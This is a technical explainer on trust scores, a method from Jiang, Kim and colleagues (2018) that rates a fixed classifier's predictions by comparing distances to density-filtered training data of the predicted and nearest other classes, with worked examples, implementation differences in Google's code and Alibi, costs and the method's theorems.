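# Trust scores: judging a classifier's predictions by distance to filtered training data

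## What problem do trust scores address?

A trust score is a number that rates one prediction of a trained classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as scans, emails or loan applications into a fixed set of classes. It compares the input's distance to training examples of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. The score is high when the predicted class is much closer and low when another class is closer, which is a reason to suspect a mistake. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method.

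Trust scores are meant for someone who has a classifier and cannot change it. For example, a hospital may be unable to retrain its model for reading chest X-rays because a vendor supplies it or a regulator has approved that exact version. The model misreads some scans, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The hospital can still score every prediction, act on those that clear a chosen threshold and send the other scans to a radiologist. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) describes this arrangement for medical images. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) also covers systems that fall back on other sensors or trigger an alarm. In each case, the score helps the user decide which predictions to accept without changing the classifier's accuracy.

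### Confidence, and why it can mislead

Most classifiers already come with a candidate score. The last layer of a neural network produces one number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and its confidence is that value, called the maximum softmax probability. This measure requires no extra computation and works fairly well. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested it on images, text and speech, and found that wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

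A classifier's confidence tends to be lower when its prediction is wrong than when it is right, but it is often not low. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one classifier's wrong predictions had an average confidence of 86%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, the averages were 80% and 66%. The digit classifier also labeled random noise as digits, with an average confidence of 91%.

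Part of the reason is the exponential in the softmax formula. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the logits gives a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%, so a modest error in the logits can produce high confidence in a doubtful prediction. Corbière and colleagues point instead to the definition of confidence as the highest class probability, which is large whether or not the prediction is right. The probability given to the true class would be a useful warning, because it is usually small when the network errs.

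Classifiers can also be highly confident on inputs far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, and almost any input, if scaled up far enough, stays inside a single linear piece. The logits there grow at different rates, so the gap between them widens without limit and confidence tends to 100%. The theorem requires unbounded inputs, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum.

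Neural networks are not always overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the networks of the time made fewer errors than earlier ones but gave less reliable probabilities. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that the newer image models ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard set of web photographs. Even a classifier whose probabilities are correct makes confident mistakes, since one in ten of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence is wrong.

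### Ranking, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

To choose which predictions to accept, the hospital needs to rank them, with the right ones near the top and the wrong ones near the bottom. This task is called error detection, though some papers call it misclassification detection or failure prediction. It differs from calibration, which requires a classifier's stated probabilities to match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right.

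The table lists ten made-up predictions of a two-class classifier, seven right and three wrong, in order of confidence.

| Rank | Confidence | Rescaled confidence | Outcome | Error rate if the user accepts down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | right | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.85 | right | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.81 | wrong | 33% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.77 | right | 25% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | right | 20% |
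| 6 | 0.81 | 0.67 | right | 17% |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.63 | right | 14% |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.58 | wrong | 25% |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.54 | right | 22% |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.51 | wrong | 30% |

The rescaled column shows the effect of temperature scaling, a popular fix for miscalibration. As described in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), the method raises every class probability to the same power, then divides by the total so that the results sum to one. This never changes the predicted class. Practitioners normally fit the power on a separate set of labelled data, but here it is one half. Rescaling lowers the average confidence from 80% to 70%, which matches the true accuracy. Expected calibration error, the usual finer measure, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. With the top five and bottom five predictions as the groups,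 it falls from 0.10 to 0.015.

The order of the predictions has not changed, so a user who accepts the top seven gets the same seven as before, including the confident error in third place. Bernhardt and colleagues made the same point with 10,000 simulated cases and two models that give identical predictions. One model's confidence equals its true chance of being right, while the other's compresses those values into the range from 0.9 to 1. Their calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, respectively, but they separated right from wrong predictions equally well. Conversely, a classifier that gave all ten predictions in the table a confidence of 70% would have the right average confidence but be useless for choosing among them.

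With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how predictions rank by confidence, because the rescaled confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the losing classes. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point this out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, correcting Corbière and colleagues and Bernhardt and colleagues, who treat the ranking as unchanged. Suppose one prediction has class probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and another has 58%, 41% and 1%. Raising the probabilities to the power of one half and rescaling them to sum to one turns the 60% into 46% and the 58% into 51%, so the second prediction now ranks higher. In practice the effect is small. When Rabanser and Papernot applied temperature scaling to three networks on CIFAR-100, calibration clearly improved, but the choice of which predictions to accept barely did.

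Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that many methods for calibrating a network during training made its errors harder to detect. These methods bring average confidence into line with accuracy, but confidence then separates right predictions from wrong ones less well than before.

Out-of-distribution detection is also a different task. It identifies inputs that come from another source or are of another kind than the training data, regardless of what the classifier predicts. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data is unfamiliar, but "ape" is still the right answer. A meerkat is also unfamiliar, and neither available answer is right. If the classifier mistakes an ordinary bear for an ape,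 it makes an error on a familiar input. An out-of-distribution detector could flag the unfamiliar ape, as intended, and miss the misclassified bear. Errors like the one on the bear may matter most in a deployed system because, as Zhu and colleagues note, most inputs there belong to known classes.

### Measuring how good a ranking is

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. The seven right and three wrong predictions in the table make 21 pairs. Two right predictions rank above the error in third place, six above the error in eighth place and all seven above the error in last place. The right prediction therefore ranks higher in 15 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 71%. A random order gives 50% on average, and a perfect order gives 100%.

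AUPR-Error is the area under the precision-recall curve when the task is to find errors. Suppose we flag predictions one at a time from the bottom of the table. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors flagged so far. The bottom prediction is an error, so precision starts at 1/1. The next error is the third prediction flagged, for a precision of 2/3, and the last is the eighth, for 3/8. Jaeger and colleagues give the standard approximation to the area, which averages the precision at these points and comes to 68% here.

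The chance level of AUPR-Error is the classifier's error rate, 30% in the table, so the metric is unreliable for comparing different classifiers. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, confidence had an AUROC of 97% on MNIST digits and 87% on CIFAR-100 photographs, so it ranked predictions better on MNIST. But its AUPR-Error was lower on MNIST, at 48% compared with 62% on CIFAR-100. The MNIST classifier erred on only 1.7% of its inputs and the CIFAR-100 classifier on 21%, and rare errors are harder to flag without false alarms.

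The risk-coverage curve is closer to what a user has to decide. It plots the error rate among accepted predictions (the risk) against the share of predictions accepted (the acceptance rate, which many papers call coverage). The last column of the table gives such a curve. Accepting everything gives a 30% error rate, and accepting the seven highest-ranked predictions gives 14%. Being stricter does not always help. The top three include the confident error, so their error rate is 33%, higher than that of the whole list.

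*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reduces the curve to one number by averaging the error rate over every possible cut-off. Lower is better. The table's ordering scores 0.187, while a perfect ordering of the same ten predictions would score 0.065 and a random one 0.30 on average. Even the perfect ordering scores above zero because some cut-offs include one or more of the three errors.

Researchers disagree about whether that dependence on the classifier's accuracy is a fault. Bernhardt and colleagues avoid the curve because a more accurate classifier gets a better curve even if its scores are no better at finding errors. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under it largely because it reflects accuracy. Some scoring methods alter the classifier, and one that makes it worse could raise its AUROC by adding easy-to-spot errors. The disagreement mostly disappears when the classifier is fixed,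 because every score then ranks the same right and wrong predictions and only the order can differ.

### A second opinion from labelled data

If rescaling confidence barely changes the order, a better order needs another source of information, such as the labelled examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses these directly. It stores the examples, measures the distance from a new input to each, and returns the label of the closest. A common variant takes a vote among the *k* closest. This requires almost no training, but the result depends heavily on the distance measure, and a single mislabelled example can determine the label returned for every input near it.

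Suppose the hospital's network labels a scan "pneumonia" while the most similar scans on file are all healthy. The disagreement is a warning, but determining whether the network or the comparison is wrong requires a standard independent of both.

The theoretical standard is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class given the input:

$$h^*(x) = \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid x)$$

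Even the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate, makes errors, because the input may not determine the answer. If 80% of patients whose scans look a certain way have pneumonia, it predicts pneumonia for all of them and is wrong about one in five. So a prediction can be wrong even if it agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, or right even if it disagrees. Nobody can run this classifier on real data, because the true probabilities are unknown, but researchers can prove things about it. The guarantees for trust scores are about whether a prediction agrees with it, not whether the prediction is correct.

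Heinrich Jiang, Been Kim and Maya Gupta of Google and Melody Guan of Stanford University presented trust scores at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2018. They noted that higher confidence does not necessarily mean a higher chance of being right, even after calibration. Their method therefore compares the classifier's prediction with that of a modified nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses labelled examples from training or validation data. It needs only the original classifier's predicted label and a way to measure distance, so the original classifier can be a black box. The trust score is a ratio of distances, not a probability. They proposed showing it to users alongside a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation. An operator could also use it to override the classifier and hand a case to a person, or to decide which cases people should handle first. They also suggested using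 it to monitor a deployed classifier for shifts in the data that might have made it less useful than at launch.

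## How is a trust score computed?

Jiang and colleagues compute the score with two algorithms. Algorithm 1 runs once for each class, before any predictions are scored, and discards the most isolated training points. Algorithm 2 runs for every new prediction and divides one distance by another.

### Removing isolated points

Algorithm 1 limits the influence of mislabelled or freak examples by keeping only the points that have plenty of company in their own class.

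Let $X$ be the $n$ training points of one class. For each point $x$, the algorithm finds the k-nearest-neighbour radius, the radius of the smallest ball around $x$ that contains at least $k$ points of $X$:

$$r_k(x) = \inf\{r > 0 : |B(x,r) \cap X| \ge k\}$$

Here $B(x,r)$ is the ball of radius $r$ centred on $x$. The point $x$ itself counts as one of the $k$ points in the ball, so with $k=2$ the radius is the distance to the nearest other point of the class.

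A small radius means a crowded neighbourhood. The usual nearest-neighbour estimate of density is $k / (n \, v_D \, r_k(x)^D)$, where $D$ is the number of coordinates and $v_D$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Within a class, only the radius differs from point to point, so the algorithm can find the lowest-density points by looking for the largest radii, without computing the density.

The cutoff $\varepsilon$ is the smallest radius that at most a fraction alpha of the points exceed:

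$$\varepsilon = \inf\{r > 0 : |\{x \in X : r_k(x) > r\}| \le \alpha n\}$$

The points with $r_k(x) \le \varepsilon$ form the high-density set of the class. The paper's rule may remove fewer than $\alpha n$ points, because it keeps all points that tie at the cutoff. An independent implementation, scio's *Trust*, rounds up instead, treating $\alpha$ as the minimum fraction to remove. For a class of four points with $\alpha = 0.2$, $\alpha n$ is 0.8, so the paper's rule removes no points while scio removes one.

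The filter does not use the classifier, so a hospital comparing three vendors' networks could filter its labelled scans once and use the result for all three, as long as it measures distance in the same coordinates each time.

### Dividing the distances

To score a prediction, Algorithm 2 finds the distance from the input to the closest remaining point of every class. Write $H_c$ for the high-density set of class $c$ and $h(x)$ for the class that the classifier predicts. The trust score is

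$$\xi(h,x) = \frac{\min_{c \neq h(x)} d(x, H_c)}{d(x, H_{h(x)})}$$

A score of 3 means the nearest other class is three times as far away as the predicted one. With only two classes, switching the prediction changes the score from 3 to 1/3.

The score exceeds 1 exactly when the predicted class is closer to the input than every other class. In that case, a nearest-neighbour classifier using the filtered points would return the same class. So a score above 1 means that the two classifiers agree, below 1 that they disagree, and exactly 1 that there is a tie. The score also shows how far the result is from a tie. Scores of 1.05 and 5 both mean agreement, but at 1.05 a small change in the input could reverse it.

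A NeurIPS reviewer of Jiang and colleagues' paper asked how well the modified nearest-neighbour classifier performs on its own. Its accuracy affects how seriously to take a disagreement between it and the network. Suppose the network is right 95% of the time and the nearest-neighbour classifier 70% of the time. Disagreements where the network is wrong make up at most 5% of all cases, and those where only the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong make up at least 25%, so the network is wrong in at most one in six disagreements. A score below 1, which indicates a disagreement, would still be a reason to look again, but most of those predictions would be correct.

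### A worked example

Let class A consist of the points (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), plus an outlier at (4,1). Class B consists of (5,0), (6,0), (5,1) and (6,1). A classifier assigns the input (4, 0.5) to class A.

Without filtering, the nearest point of class A is the outlier, 0.5 away. The nearest points of class B are (5,0) and (5,1), both at a distance of $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} = 1.118$. The score is 1.118/0.5 = 2.24, which looks reassuring but is this high only because of the outlier.

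We now apply the filter with $k=2$ and an alpha of 0.2. Each corner of A's square has another corner at distance 1, so its radius is 1. The outlier's nearest neighbour in class A is (1,1), at distance 3, so its radius is 3. The class has five points, so the filter may remove 0.2 × 5 = 1 of them. This sets the radius cutoff at 1, and the filter removes the outlier. In class B every radius is 1, so all four points stay. The points of class A nearest to the test point are now (1,0) and (1,1), both at a distance of $\sqrt{3^2 + 0.5^2} = 3.041$. The score falls to 1.118/3.041 = 0.37, so the filtered data no longer support the prediction.

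Removing the outlier is an improvement if it was mislabelled. But if class A really extends to (4,1) and the training set contains only one example from there, the filter has deleted the only evidence for a correct prediction. A filter based only on density can remove rare but genuine cases, such as an unusual form of a disease, along with the mistakes.

### Choosing k and alpha

Adding a second outlier to class A, at (4,0), shows how $k$ and alpha differ. With $k=2$, each outlier has the other at distance 1, so both have the same radius as the corners of the square and the filter cannot separate them from the corners. With $k=3$, the outliers' radius rises to 3 while the corners' radius stays at 1. But an alpha of 0.2 allows the rule to remove at most 1.2 of the six points, and because the outliers tie, it removes neither. It removes both only when alpha is at least one third. So $k$ must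 be larger than the number of points in any clump of bad points, and alpha must be at least the bad points' share of the class.

Jiang and colleagues fixed $k$ at 10 and chose alpha by cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the training data to test each candidate value. The candidates were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For each one, they flagged as many of the lowest-scoring predictions as the classifier was likely to get wrong, and they picked the alpha that put the most real errors among them. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, this means flagging the lowest-scoring 10%. To choose alpha properly, someone who cannot retrain the classifier would need labelled examples that it has not seen, because a classifier usually makes fewer errors on its own training data than on new data.

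One reviewer asked for more detail about the chosen alphas, and another about sensitivity to $k$. In the published paper, Jiang and colleagues report only that the procedure was not very sensitive to either setting. They skipped the filter on the four image datasets to save time, although their main theorem does not cover this choice. Choosing alpha by cross-validation on those datasets did not improve the results.

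### How the released code differs from the paper

Google (2018) released the method as a short Python program but does not officially support it. The program's default settings are $k=10$, an alpha of zero and no filtering. With these settings, it skips Algorithm 1, so $k$ has no effect.

The program also measures distance to the second-nearest point of each class, whereas the paper uses the nearest. In the worked example, the second-nearest points of class A are (1,0) and (1,1), and class B has two points tied at a distance of 1.118. Even without filtering, the program therefore gives a score of 0.37, while the paper's definition would give 2.24.

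Neither the code nor the paper gives a reason for this choice, but it is probably there because users may want to score the training points. Each training point is at distance zero from itself, which would make the denominator zero whenever the classifier predicts the point's recorded label. Using the second-nearest point avoids this match. Jiang and colleagues did not need this precaution in their experiments on tabular data, because they fitted the score on one half of each dataset and evaluated it on the other. The program also adds $10^{-12}$ to the denominator, so an input that coincides with two stored points of the predicted class normally gets a very large score instead of an error message.

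The score now exceeds 1 when the predicted class's second-nearest point is closer to the input than any other class's second-nearest point. With two classes, this is the same as the predicted class winning a majority vote among the three nearest points. A single outlier can no longer produce a high score, but two close together still can. For example, if class A contains both (4,0) and (4,1), its second-nearest point is 0.5 away and the score returns to 2.24.

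The code offers a second filter, which Jiang and colleagues mention but did not test. They describe it as removing examples whose neighbours' labels disagree strongly. For each training point, the program calculates what share of its $k$ nearest neighbours belongs to each class. It then sets a single cutoff for the pooled shares and keeps a point if any of its shares reaches the cutoff.

Judging from the code, this filter often removes nothing. With two classes, each point has a share of at least a half, and for any alpha below one half the cutoff is at most a half, so every point is kept. With more classes, most shares are usually zero and the cutoff tends to be zero too. The program also stores a point once for every share that passes, so the second-nearest point can be a copy of the nearest, which removes the protection against single outliers. In the worked example, with $k=3$ and an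 alpha of 0.2, the label filter keeps all nine points, stores each one twice and brings the score back to 2.24.

### Options in the Alibi library

Alibi, a Python library from the company Seldon, builds on Google's program and exposes more of its choices. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.confidence.trustscore* also has no filter by default and measures distance to the second-nearest point. But users can choose a different neighbour, or average the distances from the first neighbour to the $k$th. Averaging softens the effect of an outlier without removing it, as the example shows:

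| Distance measured to | Class A | Class B | Trust score for "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest point, no filter | 0.5 | 1.118 | 2.24 |
| Nearest point, density filter, as in the paper | 3.041 | 1.118 | 0.37 |
| Second-nearest point, no filter, the default in both programs | 3.041 | 1.118 | 0.37 |
| Second-nearest point, Google's label filter | 0.5 | 1.118 | 2.24 |
| Average of the two nearest points, no filter, an option in Alibi | 1.771 | 1.118 | 0.63 |

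Alibi's density filter does not count a point as its own neighbour, so a setting of 1 corresponds to $k=2$ in the paper. The filter can also use an average distance instead of the distance to a single neighbour.

Its label filter avoids the pooling problem by finding the largest share of each point's neighbours that carry the same label, then removing the points for which this share is lowest. This removes points from mixed neighbourhoods, but it can miss the clearest mistakes because it does not check whether the neighbours agree with the point's own label. Suppose a mislabelled point lies deep inside another class. With $k=10$, the point counts as one of its own ten neighbours, and the other nine all carry the other label. The largest share is then 90%, so the filter will probably keep the point.

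According to Seldon's *TrustScores*, the density filter works within each class, while the label filter works on the whole training set. The label filter can therefore remove many more points from one class than from another, and the program logs a warning if it removes every point in a class.

Alibi also returns the nearest class other than the predicted one. In the hospital example, the radiologist would learn which other diagnosis has stored scans closest to the new scan.

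### Units change the score

Distances depend on the units of the features. Suppose the coordinates in the worked example are lengths in centimetres, and someone records the second one in millimetres. The input becomes (4, 5), and the filter still removes the outlier. But the distance to class A is $\sqrt{3^2 + 5^2} = 5.83$ and the distance to class B is $\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2} = 5.10$, so the score rises from 0.37, a strong warning, to 0.87, a weak one, even though the objects are the same.

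Real tables often have much larger differences in scale. If one column holds a patient's age in years and another income in dollars, income determines nearly every distance. Seldon cautions that nearest-neighbour methods may be unsuitable for such data. A common remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Seldon's *Trust Scores applied to Iris* does this for a small dataset of flower measurements before removing 5% of each class by distance to the tenth neighbour. In deployment, new inputs must be standardised with the same means and standard deviations that were used for the stored data.

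Standardising is a choice about what counts as similar, since it gives an irrelevant column as much weight as an informative one. Alibi lets users replace the ordinary straight-line distance with another measure. Jiang and colleagues also allow any representation of the data, including the activations inside a neural network. Seldon's *Trust Scores applied to MNIST*, for example, compresses each digit to 64 numbers with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a short code. It then measures the distance to the fifth-nearest point of each class.

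### What it costs to store and search the data

Computing a trust score requires labelled examples for as long as the score is in use, whereas a trained classifier can run without its training data. This may be a problem for a hospital if the classifier's vendor will not share the data or privacy rules limit how long scans may be kept. The hospital could build the score from its own labelled scans instead.

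Most of the computing time goes into finding neighbours. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. A brute-force density filter would compare every image with the 5,000 in its class, computing about 250 million distances, but only once. Each new prediction would then need 50,000 distances. With 512 coordinates per image, as in the layer Jiang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, that is about 26 million coordinate differences per prediction.

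Both programs reduce this work with k-d trees. A k-d tree repeatedly splits the points along one coordinate at a time, so a search can skip regions that are too far away to matter. According to *Benchmarking Nearest Neighbor Searches in Python* (2013), finding the neighbours of all $N$ points takes time proportional to $N^2$ by brute force, and trees usually reduce this to $N \log N$. The advantage shrinks as the number of coordinates grows, typically beyond about 20, because the search can then skip few regions. Jiang and colleagues compressed their image features to 20 coordinates with principal component analysis (PCA) to save time, and found similar performance.

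Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, timed the neighbour search in a related method, which looks up several neighbours in every class. On an ordinary processor, the search took 46 seconds for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, or roughly 5 milliseconds per image. That is about as long as the classifier ResNet18 took to classify the same number of images (47 seconds). On a graphics processor, the search took 14 seconds.

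Xiong and colleagues estimate that a query would take only about 1.3 times as long with ImageNet's 1.2 million images as with CIFAR-10's 50,000, because search time grows with the logarithm of the number of points. That estimate leaves out the number of classes, which they treat separately. Their formula adds up the search time over one tree per class, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes while CIFAR-10 has ten. With the same number of coordinates, the formula gives about 83 times as much work for ImageNet. They point out that the trees can be searched in parallel, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work.

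Approximate search is another way to save time. It checks only the most promising places, so it may miss the true nearest neighbour. Jiang and colleagues note that any such method would work with trust scores. The point it returns can never be closer than the true nearest one, so it can overestimate a distance but never underestimate it. Missing the nearest point of the predicted class lowers the score and may cause a false alarm. Missing the nearest point of another class may raise the score and hide a classifier's mistake. If every distance is at most 10% too large, the score stays within a factor of 1.1 of its exact value.

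Memory use grows with the number of points times the number of coordinates. Xiong and colleagues estimate that ImageNet with 256 coordinates per image takes under 300 megabytes, but that assumes about one byte per number. At the more usual four bytes per number, the data take about 1.2 gigabytes.

Thinning the stored data saves memory and time. *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (2017) reports cutting the training set to 5% of its size without hurting a related score. One of its two methods was condensed nearest neighbours, which keeps just enough points to classify the rest correctly. This method may suit trust scores less well because it tends to keep points near class boundaries and drop those in the interior, which would make typical inputs appear farther from their own class than they are. It also tends to keep outliers, which the density filter is meant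 to remove.

Other distance-based scores also take longer to compute as the training set grows, including the one in *A Geometric Method for Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Real-time* (2022), which ran in nearly real time on moderately sized datasets. A follow-up, *Uncertainty Estimation based on Geometric Separation* (2023), added several ways to shrink the data.

The fastest version that Jiang and colleagues suggest replaces each class with its centroid, the average of its points. CIFAR-10 would then need ten distances per prediction instead of 50,000. In the worked example, the centroids after filtering are (0.5, 0.5) and (5.5, 0.5), which gives a score of 1.5/3.5 = 0.43, close to the 0.37 from the full method. But both classes in that example are compact squares. If a class consists of two separate clusters, its centroid can fall between them, far from every real example.

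## What do the theorems guarantee?

Jiang and colleagues proved four theorems about their method. Theorems 1 to 3 show that as the training set grows, the points kept by the density filter show more accurately where each class is dense. Theorem 4 uses this to show that a high enough trust score implies that the classifier's prediction agrees with that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a low enough score implies that it disagrees. One reviewer could not follow all the proofs, and another thought the analysis appeared correct. The proof of Theorem 4 takes only a few lines, but the paper only sketches the proof of Theorem 3.

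### The region that the filter estimates

The theorems treat the training points of a class as random draws from a probability density $f$. The true high-density set is the region where $f$ is at or above a certain level:

$$H_\alpha(f) = \{x : f(x) \ge \lambda_\alpha\}$$

The level $\lambda_\alpha$ is chosen so that a fraction $\alpha$ of the class's probability lies outside the region. For a normal distribution with $\alpha = 0.1$, the region is the central 90%, within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean.

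The filter returns a finite list of points, while the true set is a continuous region. The Hausdorff distance measures how far apart two such sets are:

$$d_H(A,B) = \max\Big\{\sup_{x \in A} d(x,B),\ \sup_{x \in B} d(x,A)\Big\}$$

The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point of either set to the other set. Suppose the true region is the interval from 0 to 1 and the filter keeps the points 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The point in the interval farthest from these is 0.7, which is 0.2 from the nearest one, so the Hausdorff distance is 0.2. If the filter also keeps an outlier at 1.6, the distance rises to 0.6. A small Hausdorff distance therefore rules out both large gaps and distant outliers. A small average error would not be enough, because a single stray point can determine a trust score.

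### Theorems 1 to 3

Theorem 1 covers data that spread out in all $D$ dimensions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the filtered points $\widehat{H}_\alpha$ satisfy

$$d_H(H_\alpha(f), \widehat{H}_\alpha) \le C\left(n^{-1/2D} + \left(\frac{\log n}{k}\right)^{1/2\beta}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training points in the class, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the density and $\delta$. The exponent $\beta$ describes how the density changes near the edge of the region. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, $k$ must lie between $\log n$ and $n^{2\beta/(2\beta+D)}$.

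With $k$ at the top of that range, the bound becomes the larger of $n^{-1/2D}$ and $n^{-1/(2\beta+D)}$. The first term is the error from estimating the density level that corresponds to alpha. The second is the error from recovering the region once the level is known, and no method can make this error shrink faster, up to logarithmic factors.

The theorem assumes that the difference between $f(x)$ and $\lambda_\alpha$ grows roughly like the distance from the region's edge raised to the power $\beta$. If the density were flat around that level, a tiny estimation error could add or remove a large area. The region also must not become arbitrarily thin, because a sample could easily miss a thin part.

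Theorem 2 concerns data with fewer degrees of freedom than recorded features. Photographs of an object on a turntable may have thousands of pixels, but one angle determines them all, so they lie along a closed curve in pixel space. Such a curve is a one-dimensional manifold, and the surface of a sphere is a two-dimensional one. If the data lie on a smooth manifold of dimension $d$, and the density on it never falls below some positive value, the bound has $d$ in place of $D$:

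$$d_H(H_\alpha(f), \widehat{H}_\alpha) \le C\left(n^{-1/2d} + \left(\frac{\log n}{k}\right)^{1/2\beta}\right)$$

The number of pixels no longer affects the rate. The user also does not need to know $d$, because the filter ranks points by radius alone, and their order is the same whichever dimension goes into the density formula.

Theorem 3 adds noise. A share $\eta$ of the class's points now comes from a distribution spread over all $D$ dimensions, while the rest lie on the manifold. If alpha is larger than $\eta$, the bound from Theorem 2 still holds, but for a slightly different target. The filter now estimates the high-density set of the manifold data with a smaller fraction removed:

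$$\tilde\alpha = \frac{\alpha - \eta}{1 - \eta}$$

Suppose a class has 1,000 points, 100 of them noise, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The filter removes 200 points. In the limit these are the 100 noise points and the sparsest 100 of the other 900, so $\tilde\alpha$ is about 0.11.

The filter can detect noise because noise thins out faster than manifold data at smaller scales. With $d=2$ and $D=20$, halving the radius of a small ball around a point on the manifold leaves about a quarter of the manifold data inside it but only about a millionth of the noise. Points on the manifold therefore have many more close neighbours than noise points away from it.

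The theorem assumes a mixture of points exactly on the manifold and points scattered elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues present this as the realistic case, in which data lie near a manifold. But if a scanner adds a small error to every image, no image lies exactly on the manifold, and the theorem does not apply.

Mislabelled examples are also a poor fit. A healthy scan mislabelled "pneumonia" still looks healthy, so it lies among the other healthy scans, where it may have many mislabelled neighbours. Filtering by neighbours' labels is a more natural remedy. *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (2020) gives some theoretical results on how well nearest neighbours separate clean labels from corrupted ones. It leaves open how best to describe the difficulty of a given pattern of corruption.

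### How quickly the bound shrinks

The term $n^{-1/2d}$ shrinks more slowly with $n$ as the dimension $d$ increases, and halving it takes $4^d$ times as many training points. With $\beta = 1$ and the largest allowed $k$, it shrinks more slowly than the other term when $d > 2$ and at the same rate when $d = 2$.

| Intrinsic dimension $d$ | $n^{-1/2d}$ for 5,000 points | $n^{-1/2d}$ for 50,000 points | Increase in data needed to halve it |
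|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.0045 | 4 times |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.067 | 16 times |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1,024 times |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.58 | about 1 million times |
| 26 | 0.85 | 0.81 | about 4.5 quadrillion times |

One CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images. Ten times as many would cut the term by almost half at $d=2$ and by about 4% at $d=26$.

These numbers are rates, not errors, because they are multiplied by an unknown constant $C$. $C$ depends on the shape of the density and on the units of measurement. A value of 0.85 could go with a small error if $C$ is small, and the rows are not directly comparable because $C$ may differ between them. The table does show that extra data improves the bound very little when the intrinsic dimension is high. Theorems 2 and 3 are therefore encouraging for data with thousands of features only if the intrinsic dimension, which has to be measured, is low.

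The second term is a problem in any dimension, because the bound goes to zero only if $k$ grows faster than $\log n$, and Jiang and colleagues fixed $k$ at 10 in their experiments. With $\beta=1$ and $k=10$, this term is 0.92 for 5,000 points and 1.04 for 50,000, so more data makes it slightly worse.

The proof is more demanding still. One of the density estimates it uses requires

$$k \ge 1024 \, D \log n \, \big(\log(2/\delta)\big)^2$$

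With 5,000 points in two dimensions, a 95% guarantee would require $k$ to be about 237,000, far more than the number of points. Constants in proofs of this kind are usually much larger than necessary, and the filter may work well with $k=10$. But the theorems are best read as describing what happens with a very large training set.

### Theorem 4 and its proof

Theorem 4 extends these results to the trust score. Let $M_c$ be the true high-density set of class $c$, with noise excluded as in Theorem 3, and let $\epsilon_n$ be the largest Hausdorff error over all classes. For an input $x$, let $a$ be the distance to the true set of the predicted class and $b$ the distance to the nearest true set of another class. The trust score $\xi$ estimates $b/a$.

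The theorem assumes that the same conditions as in Theorem 3 hold for every class. It also assumes a margin $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 such that, for every input and every pair of classes,

$$\frac{d(x,M_i)}{d(x,M_j)} < 1-\gamma \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(y=i \mid x) > P(y=j \mid x)$$

In other words, if an input is closer to one class than to another by a set ratio, the closer class must be the more probable one. Then, with high probability and for a large enough training set,

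$$\xi < 1 - \gamma - \frac{\epsilon_n}{a+\epsilon_n}\left(\frac{b}{a}+1\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad h(x) \ne h^*(x)$$

$$\frac{1}{\xi} < 1 - \gamma - \frac{\epsilon_n}{b+\epsilon_n}\left(\frac{a}{b}+1\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad h(x) = h^*(x)$$

The long fractions are allowances for estimation error, and they vanish as $\epsilon_n$ goes to zero. In that limit, if $\gamma$ is 0.2, a score below 0.8 means that the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a score above 1.25 means that it agrees. The theorem doesn't cover scores between 0.8 and 1.25.

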